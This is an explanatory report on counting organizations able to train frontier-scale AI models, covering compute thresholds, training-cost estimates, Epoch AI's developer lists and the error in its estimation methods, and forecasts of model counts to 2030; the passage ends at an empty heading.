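# How many organizations can train frontier-scale AI models, and how fast the number is growing

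## What does it mean to be able to train a frontier-scale model?

A frontier-scale AI model is one trained with roughly as much computation as anyone has yet used to train a model. Familiar examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time as computers process an enormous amount of text and other data. At the frontier, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and several months, and few organizations can do it. The exact number is hard to determine, partly because developers publish less about their training runs than they used to, and partly because "able to train a frontier-scale model" has at least three reasonable meanings.

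People want to know how many organizations can train frontier-scale models largely because of concern about safety. If a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe, and one careless developer would be enough, then good conduct by the best developers would not protect anyone from the others, and each new developer would add to the risk. The number may also be useful to people who think today's models are nowhere near that dangerous, because some laws set requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and officials have to plan for however many models meet that threshold.

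### Training compute

The usual measure of scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one basic arithmetic step. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing this total with the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. One A100 running at peak speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so it would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25.

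A fixed threshold is an amount of training compute that does not change as models grow. Two common ones are 10^25 FLOP, which appears in the EU's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, which appeared in a 2023 US executive order.

The link between compute and capability is empirical. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it fails. Heim and Koessler describe this chain from compute to loss to capability to risk, and they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk because every link is imperfect. Compute is a somewhat better proxy for capability, which comes one step earlier in the chain.

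Regulators and forecasters like the measure for practical reasons too. A developer can work out its training compute before the run starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. With a given training method, a developer that cuts compute to duck under a threshold ends up with a weaker model. Methods do improve, though, and that lowers the compute a given capability requires. Existing estimates of the gain run from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, and most counts of large models start from its data.)

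Sources disagree on which stages of training should count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long main run in which the model learns from raw data, and leave out post-training, the later stages that make it useful. The preamble to the EU law counts both, along with the generation of synthetic training data. In 2024 the difference looked trivial, because later fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, but it soon stopped being trivial.

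### Where compute and capability come apart

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but beat it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training techniques that appeared around September 2024 and produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Until then, developers typically spent a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model that cost about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched in overall performance by one that cost only $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train with the new techniques. A compute threshold set between the two OpenAI training runs would therefore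 include GPT-4.5 and exclude GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is the stronger model.

The largest training run has not always produced the leading model. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a Claude model from Anthropic that had a smaller pre-training run. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary because developers were scaling post-training so fast that its cost would soon rival that of pre-training, after which better models would again need more total training compute.

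Training compute also misses the gains a developer can get by using more compute when a finished model answers, for instance by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) says this sometimes takes as much compute as a small training run, and concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. The paper draws on an earlier critique by the researcher Sara Hooker, who called compute thresholds shortsighted for ignoring such gains. Heim and Koessler think her critique lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds, which they see as only a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection. Their defence is fair for a filter but weaker when a threshold is used to count organizations, because each misclassification is then an error in the count.

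When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Because this method infers compute from benchmark scores, a count of developers above a compute threshold becomes, in part, a count of developers with good benchmark scores.

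### Three ways to count

A fixed-threshold count includes every developer that has trained at least one model above a set amount of compute. OpenAI was the first to pass 10^25 FLOP, with GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The count can never fall, because a developer that has passed the threshold stays on the list.

A frontier-relative count includes developers whose largest training run is within some factor, commonly ten, of the largest run so far. The threshold rises over time because the largest runs keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer that matches the leader and then stops scaling drops out of the count in about a year and a half. Some definitions use rank instead, such as Epoch AI's label of "frontier" for a model that was among the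 top five by training compute when it was released. Rank is useful for tracking the leaders, but it can't show whether their number is growing because the size of the top group is fixed.

A capability count includes any developer with a model at least as good as a chosen reference model, whether it got there through raw compute, a more efficient method, or distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model). The count depends on the choice of reference model and test.

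Counts of frontier developers from 2024 and mid-2025 range from five to 18, depending on the definition. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, eight of them from OpenAI. They come from twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and Aramco. The largest training run with a numerical estimate is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Only five developers reach a tenth of that: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Meta is included for a model it was still training. Using capability instead of compute, Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, found 18 organizations with a model above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers.

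| Count | Line | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-relative | within a factor of ten of Grok-3 | mid-2025 | 5 developers |
| Fixed threshold | 10^25 FLOP | mid-2025 | 12 developers |
| Capability | above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena | end of 2024 | 18 organizations |

Only eight organizations appear on both Epoch AI's list of 12 and Willison's list of 18. The other ten on Willison's list, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Cohere and Tencent, had overtaken GPT-4 without any model on Epoch AI's list. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, was trained with less than half of GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Inflection had used enough compute to be on Epoch AI's list but were missing from Willison's, either because their models ranked lower or because the leaderboard did not include them. Willison's count may include a few organizations that never trained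 a large model from scratch, because leaderboards like this one also rank adapted versions of other people's models.

The frontier-relative count also isn't always the smallest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which counts models rather than developers, found four models above 10^25 FLOP for 2023 but eleven within a factor of ten of the year's largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the relative threshold was about 5 × 10^24, lower than the fixed one. The relative threshold rose above 10^25 in February 2025, when Grok-3 brought the largest known training run past 10^26 FLOP.

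Counts based on capability depend just as much on the threshold chosen. *Four frontier launches in eight days*, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in July 2026, reported that six developers had a model scoring above 50 on the firm's index of general ability, up from two in early June. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI, Z AI and Meta. Google, which any list based on compute would include, was not among them.

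Which count to use depends on which models one considers dangerous. If danger starts at a definite level of capability, every developer that has reached that level matters, including those that spent little to get there. If only the newest and strongest models are dangerous, the count should include only developers near the moving frontier. The fixed-threshold count measures neither group directly, but its threshold is the easiest to write into law and can be given a dollar cost.

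### From FLOP to chips and dollars

Pricing a training run takes two steps. The formula below is the one that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use, split in two:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

Cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

A GPU is the kind of chip used for training, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

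Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At an assumed 30% utilization, each chip sustains about 2.97 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 9.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $19 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Finishing the run in 100 days, or 2,400 hours, would require about 3,900 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost ten times as much and need ten times as many chips to finish in the same time.

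| Training compute | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.4 million | $19 million | 3,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 94 million | $187 million | 39,000 |

The cost of a training run depends on uncertain inputs. Denain and Wu allow for pre-training utilization of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Across those ranges, a 10^25 FLOP run costs between about $12 million and $56 million. Heim and Koessler estimate only $7 million, at $1.80 per GPU-hour. Their figure is probably low, because it would require each H100 to sustain about 72% of its 16-bit peak, or 36% of its higher 8-bit peak.

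GPT-4.5's training run gives a rough check on the worked example for 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of those ranges come to 86 million GPU-hours, close to the figure in the example. At 30% utilization, that would be about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the high ends would give over 4 × 10^26. Most of that range is above 10^26, but Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5, one of the most closely watched models of its year, at 6.4 × 10^25.

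Rental prices also understate the capital needed, because somebody has to buy the chips. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 costs $24,000 to $48,000 to buy, including its share of servers and networking. At that price, the 3,900 chips would cost roughly $90 million to $190 million and the 39,000 between $0.9 billion and $1.9 billion, though the owner can use them again. None of these figures includes the experiments before the final training run, which typically cost developers more than the run itself.

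Still, far more than twelve organizations could afford $19 million. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, which describes the search behind an early version of Epoch AI's list, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) wrote that it would be useful to know which organizations are capable of training such models, but they left the question outside their scope. Their data, like every count above, records the models that developers have trained and announced, so the number of other organizations that could train one if they chose to has to be inferred.

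## How many developers have trained models above fixed compute thresholds?

At least twelve developers have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and probably three or more have passed 10^26. The count of twelve comes from Epoch AI's list of 33 large models, which stops at mid-2025, so the true number in late 2026 is almost certainly higher. Hundreds of models have passed 10^23 FLOP, but the published totals are for models, not developers.

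### The twelve developers above 10^25 FLOP

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models. Five other developers made two each, and the remaining four made one each. The estimates vary a lot in quality, so the last column of the table gives the main evidence for including each developer.

| Developer | Models | Largest estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) | chips and training time for GPT-4 |
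| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | benchmark scores and likely hardware |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) | benchmark scores and remarks about cost |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth) | parameters and training data |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) | cluster size, training time, company statements |
| Zhipu | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) | benchmark scores and a guessed parameter count |
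| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | training cost, cluster, benchmark scores |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2) | the company's own figure |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) | unconfirmed parameter count and data size |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) | parameters and training data |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Pangu Ultra) | parameters and training data |
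| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) | parameters and training data |

Most of the twelve developers first passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024. OpenAI was the only one above that threshold for most of 2023, and Inflection and Google joined it before the year ended. *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI's table of large models, gives release dates for most of the others. Zhipu passed the threshold in January 2024, Anthropic in March, Nvidia in June, Meta in July, xAI in August and ByteDance in October. Mistral also passed it that year. At least ten developers had passed it by the end of 2024, and at most two more did so in the first half of 2025.

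The slowdown may be real, but by 2025 developers were disclosing less and new training methods had made compute harder to infer from the outside. Some developers could easily have crossed a threshold that year without being noticed.

### From mid-2025 to late 2026

The count of developers above 10^25 FLOP is hard to update. Epoch AI's documentation from late November 2026 lists 3,731 models in its database, 521 of them flagged as at or possibly over 10^23 FLOP. The documentation gives no total for 10^25 and no breakdown by developer at any threshold, so the current number would have to be counted from the downloadable files. A March 2026 copy on the data-sharing site DataHub has separate fields for models estimated to be over 10^25 and models that may be.

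At least twelve developers have therefore passed the threshold, unless some of the original estimates were wrong. Alibaba has probably passed it too. Its Qwen-2.5 72B fell just short in 2024, and a successor trained with only 27% more compute would have crossed it. A 10^25 FLOP training run now costs roughly $20 million, so it would be surprising if no one else had followed.

### Above 10^26 FLOP

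xAI's Grok-3 was the first model known to have passed 10^26, in February 2025. Epoch AI's list has one other model above that line, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for it is a guess. Epoch AI started from the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoned that Opus 4 was almost certainly a larger run, and put it between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That range includes values on both sides of the threshold. So by mid-2025 one developer was clearly above 10^26 and a second probably was.

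OpenAI had very likely joined them by October 2026. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship, took nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. The same article gives this as fifty million times the 18 quintillion calculations used to train GPT-1, the first model in the series, or about 9 × 10^26. Even if the estimate is several times too high, GPT-6 Astra would still be above 10^26.

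That brings the count to three: xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has more than enough hardware for a training run of this size, and is missing only because there is no reliable compute estimate for its recent models. Epoch AI's list has no estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The public record also lags. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Some people credit xAI with a run of 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer considers that claim dubious.

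### Above 10^23 FLOP

A 10^23 training run cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at late-2023 prices, which universities and small companies can afford. This threshold has the longest record, starting in 2017, when DeepMind's Go-playing models AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first to pass it. No other model came close until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020, and OpenAI's GPT-3 followed later that year.

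Rahman and colleagues counted 21 new models above 10^23 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. By April 2024 their total was 81, with another 86 that might qualify but lacked published details. (Their summary gives 11 models for 2020, but the body gives two.) Confirmed and possible models together rose from 167 then to 521 in November 2026, a threefold increase in two years and eight months, or a doubling about every 20 months. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI may have defined "possible" somewhat differently in the two years, and because its search for models has become more automated.

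The number of developers behind these models is less clear. Rahman and colleagues charted only organizations with at least four models, and named Google, Meta, DeepMind, Hugging Face and OpenAI as the most prolific. Of the 81 models, companies made 71 on their own, universities made two and government institutions made two. The other six were collaborations between companies and universities.

The number of countries training large models has barely grown. The 81 models of 2024 came from 18 countries. In August 2026, Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which uses the same Epoch AI data, listed 20 countries and territories. Most of the growth since 2024 has come from places that were already training large models.

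### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

When a developer publishes enough detail, the calculation is simple. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes. Two of them go to making a prediction and four to working out how to adjust the parameter:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure.

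The other direct method estimates compute from the number of chips and the training time, using the earlier GPU-hours formula in reverse. Epoch AI had the data to apply both methods to Meta's older Llama 2 70B. The hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP and the token method gives 8.4 × 10^23, about 9% more.

Few developers publish that much detail. Of the 3,731 models in the database, 1,429 have a figure for training compute, and only 63 have a recorded value for utilization measured this way. For any other model, estimating training compute from hardware requires an assumption about utilization.

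Leaked data suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the first model on the list, on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. That would come to about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP if every chip had run at its peak speed throughout. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies that the chips averaged about a third of their peak speed. The 90% confidence interval for that estimate runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so it is possible, though unlikely, that GPT-4 used less than 10^25 FLOP and does not belong on the list.

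Some inputs to the compute estimates are much weaker than leaked data. The parameter count for ByteDance's Doubao-pro comes from an unconfirmed post on Xueqiu, a Chinese website for investors. Its dataset size comes from another unconfirmed statement, that ByteDance had about 500 terabytes of data and used a tenth of it. Zhipu disclosed that it trained GLM-4 on ten trillion tokens, but the figure of 200 billion parameters is someone else's unsourced guess. If GLM-4 had fewer than 167 billion parameters, its training compute would fall below 10^25 FLOP.

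Epoch AI labels its estimates for these two models inconsistently. Its list of 33 marks both as high-precision, but its table of large models labels Doubao-pro "speculative" and GLM-4 "likely", which allow for errors of up to thirtyfold and tenfold, respectively, in either direction. Judging by the notes behind the estimates, the table's labels look more accurate. ByteDance and Zhipu both had the means to train at this scale and probably did, but the evidence for each is weaker than the list suggests.

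Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI rounded this up to 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 10^25. This doesn't change the number of developers, because Inflection has another model on the list.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Where none of these details exist, Epoch AI uses the benchmark method described earlier. It fits a separate S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark and takes the median of the estimates. Because training methods improve over time, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

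To test the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of some models and estimated it from their scores. It held out one model in each of four tests and all three Llama 3 models in a fifth.

| Model held out | True FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
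| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven are too high. The method wrongly put the middle Llama 3 model and Qwen-2.5 72B above 10^25, and it never wrongly put a model below that threshold. Seven estimates are too few to establish a bias, but there is good reason to expect one, because newer, more efficient models score higher with the same compute, which makes their training runs look larger than they were.

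Because of this problem, Epoch AI did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models behind the curves. It also avoided the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which get part of their performance from extra compute used while answering. The list still includes all of these models, without compute estimates, because they perform at least as well as an earlier large model and their developers had the hardware.

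Seven of the 33 models have compute estimates based only on benchmark scores. Another eight have no estimate and are listed because of their performance and their developer's resources. Inclusion therefore depends partly on model quality for these 15, of which 12 are from OpenAI or Google.

The circularity affects the count of developers much less. Without all 15 models, the other 18 still come from the same twelve developers, though the remaining evidence for Google and Mistral includes some benchmark scores. The evidence for Anthropic includes a remark by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", which fits a run somewhat above 10^25 FLOP.

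### What the count misses

Epoch AI also used performance to decide which models to examine. It reviewed every recent model from seven companies known to have enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. None of Microsoft's models made the list. Epoch AI briefly checked other developers in its database and searched public leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. On Chinese leaderboards it used a lower threshold, examining any model that outperformed models known to have been trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. This procedure is good at finding strong models, but it could easily miss a developer that used 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre model and wasn't known for its hardware.

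Epoch AI also identified 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but can't confidently rule out. If all of them were above the line, the list would grow from 33 models to 55, but the number of developers would grow only if some of the models came from companies not yet on the list. For example, adding the video generator Kling would bring in a thirteenth developer, the Chinese company Kuaishou, while adding Seedance would not change the count because its developer, ByteDance, is already on the list.

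Unannounced models are a bigger unknown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, and that a developer with one million could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. The largest developers have probably trained many unannounced models of this size, but these wouldn't change the count of developers, since those companies are already on the list. The count would be too low if an organization not on the list had secretly trained a large model. Rahman and colleagues did not know how many such models exist. They also found products whose makers had not said whether they had trained their own model, such as Salesforce's EinsteinGPT and ByteDance's Tako chatbot.

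Epoch AI does not count new releases built on a model already on its list, so the many fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-405B are not counted separately. But it counts o1 and o3 separately, while noting that each probably builds on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If either started from the same pre-trained model as GPT-4o, the list counts one large pre-training run more than once. A stricter rule would remove some models from the list, mostly OpenAI's, but all twelve developers would remain.

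### Which of the twelve still train at this scale

Inflection is the clearest case of a developer that has stopped training models at this scale. In March 2024, the month Inflection released Inflection-2.5, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (now operating as SpaceXAI) still compete at the frontier, and Epoch AI tracks the computing capacity of all five. Zhipu, now called Z AI, was one of the six developers at the top of Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, although a high score alone does not prove that a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

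The list doesn't show whether Mistral, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco have trained larger models since the ones it includes. All but Mistral have a single entry, and Huawei's and Aramco's are only about 10% above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The number of developers training above the threshold in a given year may therefore be smaller than the number that have ever done so, even as the cumulative number keeps rising.

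## How do forecasters project the number of models above a threshold?

The two detailed forecasts came out in April and May 2025. Kumar and Manning start with the total compute that developers will use for training in a year and divide it among models. Epoch AI starts with the largest single training run and estimates how many other models will come close to it. Both expect dozens or hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by around the end of the decade, compared with one or two in mid-2025.

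Both forecasts count models rather than developers, so a company that trains four large models in a year adds four to the total. Neither forecast gives the number of organizations at the frontier, and Epoch AI lists a forecast of developers as future work. Both also take their historical data from Epoch AI's database of notable models, such as those with high citations, high cost, wide use or record performance. Any gap in that database affects both forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

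### Dividing up the total

Kumar and Manning assume that the compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, and that training gets 40% of it at first and 30% in later years. The rest goes to uses such as running finished models for customers. They estimate that total training compute was 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. At that growth rate, the total would reach 5.5 × 10^26 in 2024 and 2.3 × 10^27 in 2025.

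These assumptions draw on *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean projects 3.4-fold annual growth and a 40% training share, but both figures describe the leading AI company, not the whole world. Dean expects the global stock of AI chips to grow only 2.25-fold a year, and the leader's share of it to grow about 1.5-fold a year. A growth rate of 4.1 therefore looks high for the world as a whole, and it is also higher than the growth in 2025, when the global stock tripled by Epoch AI's estimate. The 40% is an estimate of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, in a section that Dean labels "a best guess not an informed forecast".

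Kumar and Manning next divide each year's total training compute among models of different sizes, following the historical pattern. Most of a year's compute goes to models close in size to the year's largest. In 2023 the largest was Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and models within a factor of ten of it used about 90% of the year's compute, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. All smaller models together used about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than GPT-4 alone.

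Gemini Ultra alone used about 37% of the total compute. This fraction, the largest model share, is hard to predict, so Kumar and Manning draw it at random from between 5% and 50%. With 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP to divide among models in 2025, the largest model uses about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at a 5% share and ten times as much at a 50% share. When the share is high, a few very large training runs use most of the compute, whereas a low share spreads it over many models of similar size.

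Finally, they fill each size band with models. They draw models at random within a band until those models have used up the band's compute. Counting the models above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is then easy. Repeating the procedure with new random draws gives a median and a 90% interval. These are the results for the end of 2028, counting every model released up to then:

| Threshold | Median | 90% interval |
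|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

The upper end of each interval is about three times the lower end and lies further from the median. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the upper end is 141 models above the median and the lower end is 62 below it.

Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because the historical pattern they use to divide the compute comes from data that include those years. The year 2024 is a better test. Their median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and an earlier version of Epoch AI's list of such models had 24. The match is close, but one year is too short to judge the assumed growth rate with much confidence, and many of the compute estimates behind the 24 could easily be off by a factor of two.

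### Working down from the largest training run

Epoch AI's forecast has six inputs. Three determine the compute of the largest training run, and the other three determine how many models there are and how their sizes compare with the largest.

| Input | Starting point or evidence | Median assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the largest run (cost of buying the hardware) | about $3 billion at the start of 2025 | $200 billion by 2030 |
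| Hardware price-performance (FLOP per second per dollar) | Nvidia's H100, at $24,000 to $48,000 each | 1.3-fold growth a year |
| Duration of the largest run | 100 days | 13% growth a year at first |
| New notable models per year | models with a compute estimate, since 2010 | 18% growth a year |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run | the historical count since 2010 | 11% growth a year |
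| Distribution of compute across models | sizes relative to the largest run, 2010 to 2024 | same overall shape |

Multiplying the first three inputs gives the forecast's starting point. At $36,000 per H100, the middle of the price range, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that each chip sustains about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second in training, which is half its peak speed at 16-bit precision or a quarter at 8-bit. Over 100 days, the cluster would perform about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This is a reasonable starting point, since Grok-3, the largest known training run when the forecast came out, took about 4.6 × 10^26.

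The same calculation for 2030, with $200 billion of hardware, better chips and a longer run, gives roughly 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 2,000 times the 10^26 threshold.

In Epoch AI's median scenario, investment grows more slowly than the historical trend, although Epoch AI says the scenario continues that trend. Epoch AI puts the trend at about threefold growth a year, which would take investment from $3 billion to $200 billion before the end of 2028. The scenario reaches $200 billion only in 2030, which means growth of about 2.3-fold a year.

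Epoch AI estimated the sizes of the other models from how training compute was spread across notable models from 2010 to 2024. It fitted a trend line to the logarithm of training compute over time, measured how far each model fell above or below the line, and rescaled these distances so that the largest model equals 1. The resulting distribution has a few models near the top and many much smaller ones. Epoch AI found that its shape varies a lot from year to year, with no clear trend. Using the 2010 shape instead of the 2017 one can change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two.

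Epoch AI then adjusts the top of this distribution so that it contains the assumed number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run. The total number of models stays the same, so raising the number near the frontier means moving some models up from lower sizes. Finally, Epoch AI draws the year's models from the adjusted distribution and counts how many exceed each threshold. Like Epoch AI's list of large models, this count excludes versions built on an existing model, such as DeepSeek's R1.

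### Three scenarios for 2030

Epoch AI varies three of the inputs to produce a conservative, a median and an aggressive scenario. Cumulative counts are as of the start of the year, so "by 2030" covers models released up to the end of 2029.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
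| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress is disappointing. Companies finish the clusters they are already building, which cost on the order of $10 billion each, and then investment levels off. Only one or two developers keep spending at that level. Even so, 61 models pass 10^26 FLOP. This is because a $30 billion cluster could train a model with more than 10^28 FLOP by 2030, and many smaller models would still be above the threshold.

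In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to earn trillions of dollars within a decade, and developers spread the money across many large models. In this scenario, more than 50 models a year are within a factor of ten of the largest.

The scenarios are partly a matter of judgement. Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff for forecasts in March 2025, and the paths it chose for investment and for the number of models near the frontier roughly agree with the average answer. The aggressive scenario assumes that 18% of each year's notable models are near the frontier, a share Epoch AI chose mainly to match an earlier staff forecast. The figures 61 and 528 therefore come from two deliberately extreme scenarios and are not the ends of a confidence interval. The forecast includes 80% intervals around each scenario, but these reflect only uncertainty in the inputs that are the same in every scenario.

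The number of notable models per year is one of the less certain inputs. The median scenario assumes it grows exponentially, but a linear trend, in which the annual count rises by three or four each year, fits the 2010 to 2024 data slightly better, and the conservative scenario uses that trend. Epoch AI prefers exponential growth because it fits better when the data start in 2000, and because the number of AI publications has grown exponentially.

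The number of notable models with a known training compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thinks this is mostly a recording delay, because a small model may need years to collect enough citations to qualify as notable, and a year-old copy of the database showed a similar drop that began earlier. This explanation is plausible, but part of the drop could be real or come from developers disclosing less. The aggressive scenario assumes that the whole drop is due to delay and extrapolates the 25% annual growth of 2010 to 2021.

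### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI varied one input at a time, from its lowest to its highest value, to see how much the projected number of models above 10^26 FLOP changed. In the first years, the most important input is the number of models trained with nearly as much compute as the largest run. The largest runs in those years use only a few times 10^26 FLOP, so a model has to be near the frontier to pass the threshold. By 2030 this input hardly matters, because a model can use hundreds of times less compute than the largest run and still pass.

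The total number of notable models affects the projection more over time because, in the median scenario, 10^26 FLOP goes from a frontier amount of training compute in 2025 to an average one in 2030. If developers release 61 notable models in 2025 and the number grows 18% a year, they will release about 440 from 2025 to 2029. The median count of 235 models above the threshold is a little over half of that. By then, the number of models released matters much more than how far the largest training run pulls ahead.

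The projected number of models above a threshold depends less on investment than on the total number of models or the distribution of compute, even though investment ranges from $30 billion to $1 trillion. Hardware efficiency and training time have the least effect.

### The power-supply check

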